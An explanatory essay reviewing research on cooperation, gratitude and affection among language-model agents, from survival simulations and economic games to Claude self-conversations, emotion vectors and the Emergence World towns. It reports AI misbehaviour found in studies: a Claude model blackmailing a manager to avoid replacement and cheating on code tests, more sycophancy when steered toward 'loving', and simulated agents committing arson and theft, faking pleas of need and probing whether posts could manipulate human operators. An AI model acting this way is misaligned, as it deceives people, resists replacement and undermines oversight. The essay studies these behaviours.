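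Robbery makes the group poorer because each attempt uses up 1 of the robber's points. Between two agents of equal strength, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time and takes 3 points from the victim, so on average the robber gains 0.8 points and the victim loses 1.8. Having a child takes 10 points from the parent, but the child starts with only 3, so it will probably die unless somebody feeds it. Children inherit their parent's character exactly.

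Zhou and colleagues built in a good deal of reciprocity besides the four paragraphs. Agents see the last 15 steps of events that concern them, and must write down anything older that they want to remember. The designers gave them a detailed form for these notes, with spaces for what each agent has done to the other, who took part in a hunt, whether whoever killed the prey shared fairly, and whether to retaliate. They also told agents to start planning retaliation if the killer had not shared after three steps. Before acting, each agent checks that its plan fits its character.

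To check that agents acted in character, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, guess each agent's character from its behaviour. GPT-5 was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Its accuracy fell to 78 per cent when the agents had no long-term memory, and to 67 per cent when they also lost the planning and checking steps.

### Which characters lasted

Zhou and colleagues ran the world 20 times, for up to 80 steps each. Eight runs used a baseline with plentiful food, two rounds of talking and sharing before each round of hunting, and agents who could see one another's characters. Each of the other settings changed one of these conditions. The table shows the number of runs in which each character had living members at the end. More than one character could survive in a run.

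| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talking and sharing | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden characters | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that mutual help drives survival, and that the universal and reciprocal characters are the most stable. The totals fit this conclusion, but the baseline results fit it poorly, because kin-focused agents did best there and reciprocal agents lasted no more often than selfish ones. With four runs in each of the other settings and two founders per character, a difference of one or two runs could easily be due to chance.

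The largest change was among the kin-focused agents, which survived in six of the eight baseline runs but in none of the eight runs with scarce food or less time to talk. In the baseline, they accepted help from universal agents, did less than their share for the group and spent the surplus on their families. Once a family was large enough, it could support itself. When food was scarce, others avoided them as partners. When they had less time to talk, they held back from hunts because they wanted a firm promise of help first.

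The result for universal agents is surprising because unconditional cooperators usually lose to defectors in evolutionary models. Several features of this world protect them. Zhou and colleagues told reciprocal agents to treat universal agents as allies, and universal agents may stop working with anyone who exploits them. All agents can also see each other's health, so false claims of need would be easy to detect.

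Agents that trusted each other sometimes gave away too much, expecting help later, and then none had anything to spare.

### The cost of judging others, and selfish agents that attack each other

Zhou and colleagues highlight two mechanisms that they did not write into the prompts. They call the first the "cost of moral judgment". Working out whom to trust takes time, which matters in a short life, and an agent may reject a good partner by mistake. Universal agents largely avoid this problem because they help without first judging others, and nobody mistakes them for an enemy because they never rob or fight.

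When characters were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones, but the survival counts do not show that this harmed them. Reciprocal agents survived in two of four runs with hidden characters and in two of eight with visible ones. The evidence for the mechanism therefore comes from what agents did and wrote in particular runs, rather than from which characters survived.

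In the second mechanism, "self-purging", selfish agents saw others of their own kind as rivals when food was scarce and attacked them first. This may not be the main reason they died out, since Zhou and colleagues describe killings as rare. In a separate simulation with only selfish agents, the population grew quickly and then almost disappeared. Zhou and colleagues attribute this collapse to the agents' failure to hunt together once the plants ran out. No prompt instructed selfish agents to attack each other, but theirs described them as willing to fight for resources and caring about nobody else.

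Two rewritten versions of the prompts barely changed how faithfully agents acted in character. The baseline result was also similar with two other models. Kin-focused agents did best in seven of eight runs with Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5, compared with six of eight with the original model, GPT-5-mini. Zhou and colleagues tested the other settings only with GPT-5-mini, so the evidence that universal and reciprocal agents do better in harder conditions comes from one model.

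The study can't show where care or gratitude comes from, because the researchers supplied the dispositions and selection determined which ones lasted, as in Nowak and Roch's model of gratitude. There was no mutation, so no agent could develop a fifth character or change from selfish to reciprocal. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents were following instructions, and claim only that the fate of each character in the population was emergent.

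### Sharing and killing without assigned characters

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested how language models behave without an assigned character or goal. Its world is based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Staying still uses one unit of energy per step, moving uses two, and a food source supplies 50. Agents can share energy, have children, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt contained these rules and a warning that an agent without energy would die, but no instruction to survive.

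When food was plentiful, agents shared it without being told to, though how much they shared depended on the model. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared less in periods when they attacked more, and GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce but rarely shared. Sharing in these conditions is weak evidence of care, because agents with plenty of food give up little by sharing it.

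Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In a second version they added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared:

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" version | Shared, "game" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
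| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scarcity led only three of the eight models to attack. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests as few as six trials in each condition. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku is large, and both faced the same situation.

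Haiku's sharing looks like care because a gift creates no extra value. One unit keeps either agent alive for one more step, so an agent that expects nothing back should give only if its welfare weight for the other is at least 1, compared with one third in the earlier food example. However, Masumori and Ikegami don't report whether the other agent gave anything back, and a model trained to be helpful may share without considering what it will lose.

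Again, agents' warm words did not reliably predict how they acted. One agent apologised to its neighbour, explained that it needed energy to survive and announced that it was attacking. The experiment did not test gratitude, since nobody compared how agents treated a neighbour that had fed them with how they treated one that had not. The agents' notes lasted only three steps, so they could easily have forgotten an older favour.

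### Advice passed from one generation to the next

Agents can also inherit advice about how to treat others. The earlier *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, half the agents decided how much to give to a partner, who received twice that amount, and then the roles switched. No agent played the same partner twice, but a donor could see how much its current partner had given in the previous round and how generous that partner's previous partner had been before that.

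After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most units move on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. This continues for ten generations. If no agent ever gave anything, each would finish with 10 units. If every agent always gave everything, the average would be 30,720 units, because each unit doubles when given.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash societies changed little and GPT-4o societies became slightly less generous. But only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. Agents in those runs gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their units in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may need a certain level of initial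 generosity to succeed, though five runs are too few to locate a threshold.

In another version, a donor could punish its partner by spending units to destroy twice as many of the partner's units. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer. More of the Claude societies prospered than before, although their agents punished in only about one encounter in 1,700. The possibility of punishment alone may have encouraged giving, or the improvement may have been due to chance.

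The game tests downstream reciprocity and rules out direct gratitude, because agents cannot repay their benefactors. It is also unclear why generosity rose. New agents in the best Claude run were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while those in the best GPT-4o run were often less generous. Each model may therefore have tended to revise the advice in a particular direction, whether or not generous agents scored higher.

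Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing evolution with and without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment that includes a neutral condition for this purpose. The agents don't know the rules of their market, so they can't plan a strategy around them. The experiment builds on Vallinder and Hughes's method but doesn't repeat their donor game.

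### Reasoning and reduced giving

People who decide quickly in sharing games sometimes give more than people who take their time, though psychologists dispute why. Li and Shirado (2025) looked for a similar pattern in language models in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. They first used a four-player public goods game. Each player keeps its money or contributes it to a common fund, which the experimenters double and divide equally among the four. A player who contributes one unit gets half a unit back, and the other three get 1.5 units in total. Giving is therefore worthwhile for an agent with a welfare weight above one third, the same threshold as in the food example.

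GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by 58 per cent. However, the reasoning was not neutral, because GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same four companies. They added a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which the model divides a sum with a partner who has no say. Each pair of figures gives the result without reasoning first:

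| Models | Helped in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the fund | Average share given by the dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

Every reasoning model gave less, but how much less varied greatly. Claude with extended thinking still helped in nearly every prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek V3 rarely helped even without reasoning. All these models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

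Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. Mixed groups fell in between. Reasoning had led the o1 agents to the choice that is best for one selfish player in a single round, and they all earned fewer points as a result.

Other experiments suggest that reasoning does not always make agents selfish. Vallinder and Hughes asked their agents to think step by step before every donation, and three Claude societies still became more generous. The universal agents in the hunting world also wrote out their reasoning before each action, although their prompt told them to care about everyone. Li and Shirado also found that o1 cooperated more when it had more to share and when it played with generous GPT-4o partners. Reasoning seems to remove a habit of giving to anyone, and the behaviour that replaces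 it depends on the model, the instructions and the other players. The single-round games cannot show whether reasoning also weakens gratitude, because nobody in them had done the model a favour.

### Responding to the situation or to a familiar story

Agents in these studies did respond to some features of their situation. In the donor game, donors cooperated less when they saw less of their partners' past behaviour, which suggests that they were using this information. The o1 agents adjusted to how much their partners gave.

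But models may also be following advice from their training text, which is partly why Li and Shirado did not tell them that the public goods game had more than one round. GPT-4o attacked less when its prompt included one sentence about a game, which is the clearest evidence that wording matters. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the original attacks reflected a real survival instinct. It could equally mean that the first prompt resembled a survival story and the second a friendly game. They also asked agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings", which invites a model to write like a fictional character. They attribute the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing, so by their own account the instinct comes from the training text.

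The hunting world has the same difficulty. In many stories, selfish characters turn on each other and generous ones find loyal friends. A model that plays all the parts could reproduce this pattern without working out which behaviour keeps an agent alive. The rewritten prompts don't rule this out, because they kept the same characters and story.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the story and changing the payoffs. Suppose a lone hunter could kill any animal safely, and food lost half its value whenever one agent gave it to another. Mutual help would then be wasteful, so agents that respond to their situation should share less unless somebody is close to death, even if they care about each other. If reciprocal agents still divided every kill among their friends, they would be following the story. The experimenter could also keep the original payoffs and remove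 the story, replacing the hunters with numbered accounts and the moral characters with plain rules about which accounts to support. If the same kinds of agent still survived, familiar tales of virtue and selfishness would be a much less likely explanation.

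## Mutual gratitude between two copies of a language model

The hunters and donors in those simulations had something to gain from one another. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 with no food, points or story, and gave them only an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". The copies soon thanked each other profusely, and many of the conversations resembled a shared prayer by the end.

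According to the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests, 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations quickly turned to consciousness and the copies' own existence. The copies were always warm and enthusiastic, and they moved from philosophy to expressing gratitude to each other and using spiritual or poetic language. By the 30th turn, most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and they often included Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or blank space instead of words. In one example, the copies began by asking how they might differ from each other and ended with one writing "Silence" and the other "Perfect stillness".

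Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The company says it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way.

The card also gives word counts for 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "love" appeared in 95 per cent, 53 times on average. The twelve words listed don't include "gratitude" or "thank", so the evidence that the copies thanked each other comes from Anthropic's description and the excerpts it printed. Some of the averages are misleading. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine tenths of the total.

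Two variations help to narrow down the causes. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. They had already thanked each other profusely, but the spiritual language and silences had usually not begun. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13 per cent of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, Claude started by planning a criminal network and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

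### How the endings changed in later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview repeated the experiment with several generations of Claude. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, with varied wordings of an instruction that it could act freely.

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| All tested models from the 4.5 generation on | Spiritual bliss | 0% |
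| Sonnet 4.6 | Exchange of single emoji | 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | Exchange of single emoji | 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The drop to zero is too large to be due to chance. If a model still reached bliss in more than about 1.5 per cent of conversations, a sample of 200 would probably have included at least one case.

The 32 per cent figure for Opus 4.1 is harder to compare with the 2025 results for Opus 4. In the later study, Anthropic describes the bliss ending as long runs of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, so a conversation that ended in quiet talk of cosmic unity might not have counted.

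Consciousness was the main subject in 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, often about whether it had any experience. Average emoji use fell from 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5, and was 37 for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists no separate section on self-conversations in its table of contents. It describes the model's apparent mood in training and use as neutral to mildly positive.

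### Why the conversations drift

The simplest explanation of this gratitude is that Claude has a slightly warm character and each copy answers warmth with a little more warmth. A person would normally interrupt this by changing the subject or asking for something, but another copy doesn't. As an invented example, if every reply were 10 per cent warmer than the message before it, the conversation would be about twice as warm after seven replies and 17 times as warm after 30. If every reply were instead 5 per cent cooler, only about a fifth of the warmth would be left after 30.

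On this account, a small change in training could make the pattern vanish from one generation to the next, which fits the table. The same process could amplify other habits, such as answering an emoji with an emoji or commenting on the conversation, which would explain the newer endings. The account also fits the early exits, since the copies would have time in seven turns to reach profuse thanks but not bliss. Jake Eaton, who interviewed Anthropic's Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, likewise described the copies as converging "in some sort of feedback loop".

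Traits other than warmth may also build up during a conversation. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that each turn could make the conversation simpler, more about itself, more confident or harder to contradict. A phrase like "everything is one" has all four qualities. The post gives this drift as the most likely explanation for the bliss state. A commenter recalls that copies of a GPT model drifted towards mathematics instead, and takes this as evidence against the explanation. But the commenter was relying on memory, and a different model could be amplifying a different habit.

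That flexibility is also a weakness, because the explanation could fit almost any repetitive ending. Researchers could test it by pairing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5. If the drift depends on two warm models responding to each other, the less warm model should slow it.

Another possible cause is the training text. Language models learn from many stories about machines that become conscious, and from a great deal of writing about meditation and Eastern religion. Two AIs with nothing to do could resemble the opening of such a story. This would explain why the conversations became spiritual rather than moving to another subject. But it would also lead us to expect the pattern in later models, because the old text still exists and people have since published more about Claude's bliss, and the pattern disappeared. Developers may have filtered out this text or trained against its influence, but then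 the change in training explains the difference between versions.

The third explanation is that the copies really prefer this state and steer towards it. Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts and asked what it made of them. The model said the interactions were joyous, if it had any experience at all, and concluded that they should continue. One commenter on *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* treats this as near proof of a preference. The post's author replies that Claude could call a state joyous without having steered towards it, and that a preference does not explain why the copies chose bliss over tasks Claude had favoured in other tests, such as writing a guide to building a cheap water filter.

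The early exits also count against a preference for bliss, because copies that were free to stay usually left before reaching it, though they may not have known it would follow. The safety tests are better evidence for a preference, since the model drifted away from an assigned task, but amplification could also cause that drift.

The change between versions doesn't show whether Opus 4 had such a preference, because later training could have removed it. Researchers could test this better with a single model, by describing the bliss ending to it and then letting it choose between a conversation that ends that way and a task it normally likes. If it repeatedly chose the conversation, that would be evidence of a preference.

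The post also considers whether the copies lose track of which is which, or fall back on spiritual phrases because these require little memory. If so, more capable models should cope better. Bliss did disappear as the models improved, but more than half of the conversations between 4.6 models collapsed into single emoji, which suggests that they were not coping well. Anthropic notes that all the models lacked direction when they had no outside goal. Some pairs invented a small task to do together but dropped it within a few turns.

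Amplification seems to fit the results best, and the spiritual theme seems to come from the training text. This is a guess until someone measures how each model responds to messages of different warmth.

### "Loving" and "grateful" inside a model

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model when it writes warmly. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of 171 emotions, including "loving", "grateful" and "thankful", in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

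A language model turns each fragment of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. They averaged the activations over the "loving" stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns common in neutral text. The result was the "loving" vector, a direction in which the activations tend to move when a story involves love.

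Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged 5 and 2 in the loving stories and 3 and 2 across all emotions. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the "loving" vector, (2, 0). Researchers could detect the concept by looking for a high first activation, and steer the model towards it by raising that activation while the model writes.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that a measure of "loving" rose just before Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of eight users whose mood differed from the likely mood of the reply, including one who called its last response useless. This supports the idea that Claude has a warm character. But conversations between two copies stopped ending in bliss with Sonnet 4.5's generation, so the warmth must also grow as the copies talk for them to reach that ending.

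Their comparison of Sonnet 4.5 before and after its training as an assistant suggests why it might not. That training made "exuberant" and "enthusiastic" less active and "reflective" and "brooding" more active. When praised lavishly, the earlier version said it was flattered, while the finished model said it was a bit uncomfortable. A copy that reacts like this would break a loop of compliments. The researchers did not make the same comparison for Opus 4, so this link is plausible but not demonstrated.

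Strengthening "loving" made Claude more sycophantic, or readier to tell people what they want to hear, while weakening it made Claude harsher. In one example, a user claimed to have painted a flood six months before it happened and was scared to paint more disasters. Claude normally explained this politely as coincidence and selective memory. With "loving" strengthened by a tenth of the activations' usual size, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint happier scenes. With "loving" weakened by the same amount, it rejected the claim more bluntly than usual.

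The strengthened reply sounds more affectionate but seems less caring, because it is worse for a frightened person who needs to know that the paintings do not cause or predict floods.

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities drawn from a list of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. Strengthening "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77 per cent of the time. Claude only stated its choices, so it gave up nothing by making them.

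The paper's main text gives no separate result for strengthening "grateful", which leaves open whether doing so would make Claude repay favours or only say thank you more often. *Persona Vectors in Games* reports that steering a model towards forgiveness made its words kinder but its choices less forgiving, so more grateful language may not mean more grateful behaviour.

Emotion vectors can change a model's actions as well as its words. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered that the manager responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials without intervention and in 72 per cent when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector. In a programming test, strengthening the same vector made the model cheat more often with no clear sign of emotion in its writing. A "grateful" vector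 might similarly change how much a model helps without changing how much thanks it expresses.

These vectors are poor candidates for representing lasting attachment because they mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to write, and the same vectors apply to Claude, the user and characters in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a signal that would follow one character's emotion throughout a conversation. The one they found worked on their test dialogues but picked out little emotional content in ordinary documents. Claude can still look back at earlier messages, so it could treat an old partner differently without keeping an emotion active throughout.

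Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, questions how much detecting an emotion in a language model's activations proves. He instead used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. He tested them on stories about twelve emotions, written to avoid naming the emotions, and averaged the vectors over each story, ignoring word order. This method ranked a story with the right emotion above one with another emotion 84 to 88 per cent of the time, so a story's vocabulary can indicate grief, for example, even without the word "grief".

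Barenholtz had to use newly generated stories because the originals were not available, and his method does not address the steering results. It also does not easily explain one of the original checks. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a message about a painkiller, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later stages of processing, whereas an average of fixed word vectors would hardly change. So the emotion vectors probably capture more than vocabulary, but the best evidence that they matter is that steering with them changes what Claude does.

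### Thanks without a favour

In the self-conversations, the copies had done nothing for each other before the thanks began, unless an interesting reply counts as a favour. Even if it does, both copies gave and received such replies in every conversation, so we can't compare them with a copy that received none. After the thanks, neither copy had a choice about whether to help the other, and writing the thanks used up nothing that either copy needed. The experiment therefore could not have detected gratitude as defined here, even if the copies had it.

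The closest thing to a favour appears in an excerpt from a conversation between two copies of Mythos Preview, which wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised to stop replying so that the other could have the last word, and the other thanked it for "a real gift". According to Anthropic, they then kept exchanging emoji and goodbyes. The first copy gave up nothing by making the promise, and neither kept to the agreed ending, although they may have been unable to stop because the conversation was set to run for 30 turns.

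To test for gratitude, an experimenter could give each copy its own problem to solve and a fixed number of words for the whole session. In some runs, copy A would use 200 of its words to correct a mistake in copy B's work. In other runs, the program running the experiment would supply the same correction, and in a third set, A would use the 200 words to compliment B. Later A would run short of words, and B could give it some of its own. If B gave more after A's correction than after the program's, it would be responding to A's help. If A's compliments had the same effect as its correction, warm language would be enough to make B give more.

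The experimenter could then repeat the test with the "grateful" vector strengthened in B. If B thanked A more but transferred no more words, steering would have affected only B's expression of gratitude. If B transferred more words regardless of what A had done, steering would have made it more generous rather than more grateful. A larger increase after A's help than in the other runs would suggest that steering had made B more grateful.

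In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a selfish copy may help because it expects the other copy to make the same choice. It compares 2 points for mutual help with 0 for mutual refusal, and so helps without caring about the other copy. The experimenter should therefore let B make the final choice alone, when A can no longer affect B's result, and should repeat the test with two different models.

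It is also unclear what attachment to a particular partner would mean between copies. If the experimenter replaced A with another copy and gave it the full transcript, B could not tell. A copy could therefore bond only with whichever copy shares its history. To test for such a bond, the experimenter could let B divide its spare words between a copy that has the transcript and a fresh copy that needs the words just as much.

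## A declared romance in a town of language-model agents

Unlike the copies of Claude in Anthropic's conversations, the agents in the simulated towns of *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) had things to give each other and more than one possible partner. The company Emergence AI ran five towns for 15 days each, with ten agents in each. The agents had the same names, jobs and rules in every town, and only the language models behind them differed. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

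An agent loses energy constantly and dies when it has none left. It needs credits to recharge. Each agent starts with three and earns more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also pay credits to each other or steal them. A gift of one credit can therefore keep a neighbour alive, but it leaves the giver with less to live on. An agent also dies if 70 per cent of the residents vote to remove it.

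The agents have the lasting memory a relationship needs. The program records what happens to each of them, they keep diaries, and a separate store holds the label each agent has given to each of the others. These labels appear in the agent's prompt every time it acts, along with a level of trust and a reason. The agents have more than 120 tools, including tools for hugging, kissing, paying, punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. Their instructions describe the last three as crimes, but the program allows them.

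These agents had no assigned moral character, unlike the hunters in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, but the designers encouraged affection. They prompted every agent to "hug, kiss, flirt" because gestures are more memorable than words. Each agent also had a need for influence, which it could satisfy by writing a good blog post or by kissing, hugging or punching somebody. An agent might therefore kiss a neighbour to meet its own need.

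### Mira and Flora

Mira, a behaviour analyst, and Flora, a resource strategist, labelled each other romantic partners, according to ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026). As the town's government broke down, they set fire to the town hall, a seaside pier and an office tower. Other agents, worried by their behaviour, drafted an "agent removal act". Mira broke off the relationship, and the residents voted on whether to remove Mira. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own account of the study, reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Mira described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence", and wrote "See you in the permanent archive" in its last message to Flora.

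These accounts describe labels, fires and messages, but they don't mention either agent giving up credits or energy for the other. Burning buildings together doesn't show care for a partner. It also harmed everyone else, because a fire closes a building for four hours and the town hall was where agents voted.

Mira gave up a great deal by voting for its own removal, especially since the prompt told agents that their ultimate goal was to live and thrive. But the reason it wrote in its diary concerned its own coherence, not Flora's welfare or the town's. The relationship also lasted less than 15 days, so it is poor evidence of lasting attachment.

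Another possible explanation for the romance is that Mira was testing how its partner would respond. Its assigned role was to run social experiments, set up trust tests and engineer interactions between agents. Emergence AI reports that Mira also tested whether its posts on the town billboard could manipulate the human operators.

### Which world they lived in

Infobae's *El experimento más extraño con IA* (2026) places the couple in the all-Gemini world, while ThePrint places them in the mixed one. The two worlds are easy to confuse because every world had a Mira and a Flora, and both ran on Gemini in the mixed world too.

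Mira was probably voted out in the mixed world, judging by the figures that Akkil and colleagues report. All ten agents in the Gemini world were still alive at the end, so she cannot have been voted out there. Only three of the ten survived in the mixed world, where Flora and Mira committed far more violations than anyone else.

This argument assumes that the story and the figures come from the same run. Emergence AI ran each world several times and reported one representative run. Readers could check the assumption against the full record of the agents' actions, but in June 2026 the public repository for *Emergence World* still listed that record as "coming soon".

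The crime totals differ too. In the mixed world, Akkil and colleagues attribute 237 violations to particular agents, 114 of them to Flora and 102 to Mira. Emergence AI gives a total of 352 for the same world, and neither account explains the difference. A third count, of 600, comes from a language model that judged every action in the log. It includes lies, failed attempts and diary entries that mention a crime, so it greatly overstates the number of crimes.

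The figure of 237 is the most useful for the couple's story because it shows who did what. It includes 28 fires set by Flora, but the paper elsewhere puts the number of fires in Flora's arson campaign at 56. With either number, Flora and Mira committed about nine tenths of the violations.

The company's totals are more convenient for comparing worlds because they cover all five: 683 crimes in the Gemini world, 352 in the mixed world, 183 in the Grok world, two in the GPT-5-mini world and none in the Claude world. ThePrint gives 204 for Grok, but the company's figure is closer to the source.

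### What the relationship score counts

To declare a relationship, an agent chooses one of 20 labels for another agent, such as collaborator, rival, best friend or romantic partner. Each of the ten agents can label nine others, so there are 90 possible links. The "bonds" score is the share of these links that agents declared at any time during the run. Agents in the Gemini world declared 43, which gives

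43/90 = 0.48.

A link from A to B counts even if B declares nothing in return, and it still counts after the relationship ends. Mira and Flora therefore added two links, or about 0.02, to their world's score, and their separation did not reduce it. A rival also counts the same as a romantic partner, so the Gemini world would still have scored 0.48 if all 43 links had been rivalries.

Akkil and colleagues measure the variety of labels separately, with Simpson's index of diversity:

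*D* = 1 − Σ*p*²,

where *p* is the share of links that carry a particular label. The index is the chance that two links picked at random, with the same link allowed twice, have different labels. For example, if half of the links were collaborators, 30 per cent rivals and 20 per cent romantic partners, *D* would be 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. Three equally common labels would give 0.67, and five would give 0.80.

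The table combines these scores with the company's crime totals. It leaves out the Grok world, where all the agents died within about four days.

| World | Bonds | Labels used, out of 20 | Simpson's index | Credits transferred per agent per day | Crimes | Alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.36 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini | 0.48 | 9 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 0.38 | 12 | 0.81 | 4.44 | 352 | 3 |
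| GPT-5-mini | 0.01 | 1 | 0.00 | Not calculated | 2 | 0 |

The Gemini world had both the densest bonds and the most crime. The two can occur together because being punched or robbed gives an agent a reason to declare a rival, and two agents who are close can still attack everyone else.

All the agents in the Gemini world survived despite the violence because punches and fires do not kill anyone in this simulation. The GPT-5-mini world had hardly any crime, but its agents talked about cooperation without doing what they needed to survive, and all of them died within a week.

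Agents in the mixed world transferred the most credits, but most of them died. They may have given more because more of them were in danger. The total may also include payments, and it counts the same credit again each time two agents pass it back and forth. A better measure of care would count only credits given by an agent with few left to one confirmed to be close to death.

### False pleas for help

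The Claude world had no crimes, but it had the most cases of agents lying about being in need. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits, would soon shut down and needed one, when credit records showed that it still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false pleas in the Claude world, seven in the mixed world, four in the Grok world and three in the Gemini world.

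There were fewer separate lies than false messages, because a plea sent to five neighbours counted five times. The 29 messages first flagged in the Claude world came from about six episodes. Eleven of them came from two experiments in which agents planned to spread false claims and study the response, and Akkil and colleagues counted these separately. The remaining 18 false pleas may therefore come from only about four episodes.

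Even a few liars can discourage agents from helping each other. Suppose giving a credit takes one unit from the giver and brings three units to an agent about to die, but only one to an agent pretending to be. A giver with a welfare weight of 0.5 should answer an honest plea. If half of all pleas are false, the average gift brings two units, which the giver values at one, the same as its own loss. If more than half are false, it should ignore every plea it cannot check. For a giver with a weight of 0.4, the limit is a quarter. When liars fake pleas to gain a few credits, honest agents may die because nobody believes them.

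The prompt gave agents some protection by showing them the broad range each neighbour's credits fell in, much as the hunters in Zhou and colleagues' simulation could see one another's health.

It is unclear why the Claude agents made the most false pleas. Pleading works only if others respond, so agents may have more reason to plead in a peaceful town where they trust each other. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude, because a Gemini model searched the logs for lies, and Akkil and colleagues warn that it may have missed more of them in the Gemini world.

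The same model also flagged honest messages as deceptive. Of the 28 messages it flagged in the mixed world, the records confirmed only 12, and some of the others were true complaints about theft or arson. Without the credit records, the study would have counted honest victims as liars.

### How agents behaved among other models

Akkil and colleagues also compared each model's violations in its own world with those of the same model in the mixed world. The table gives violations as a percentage of all actions:

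| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.04 |

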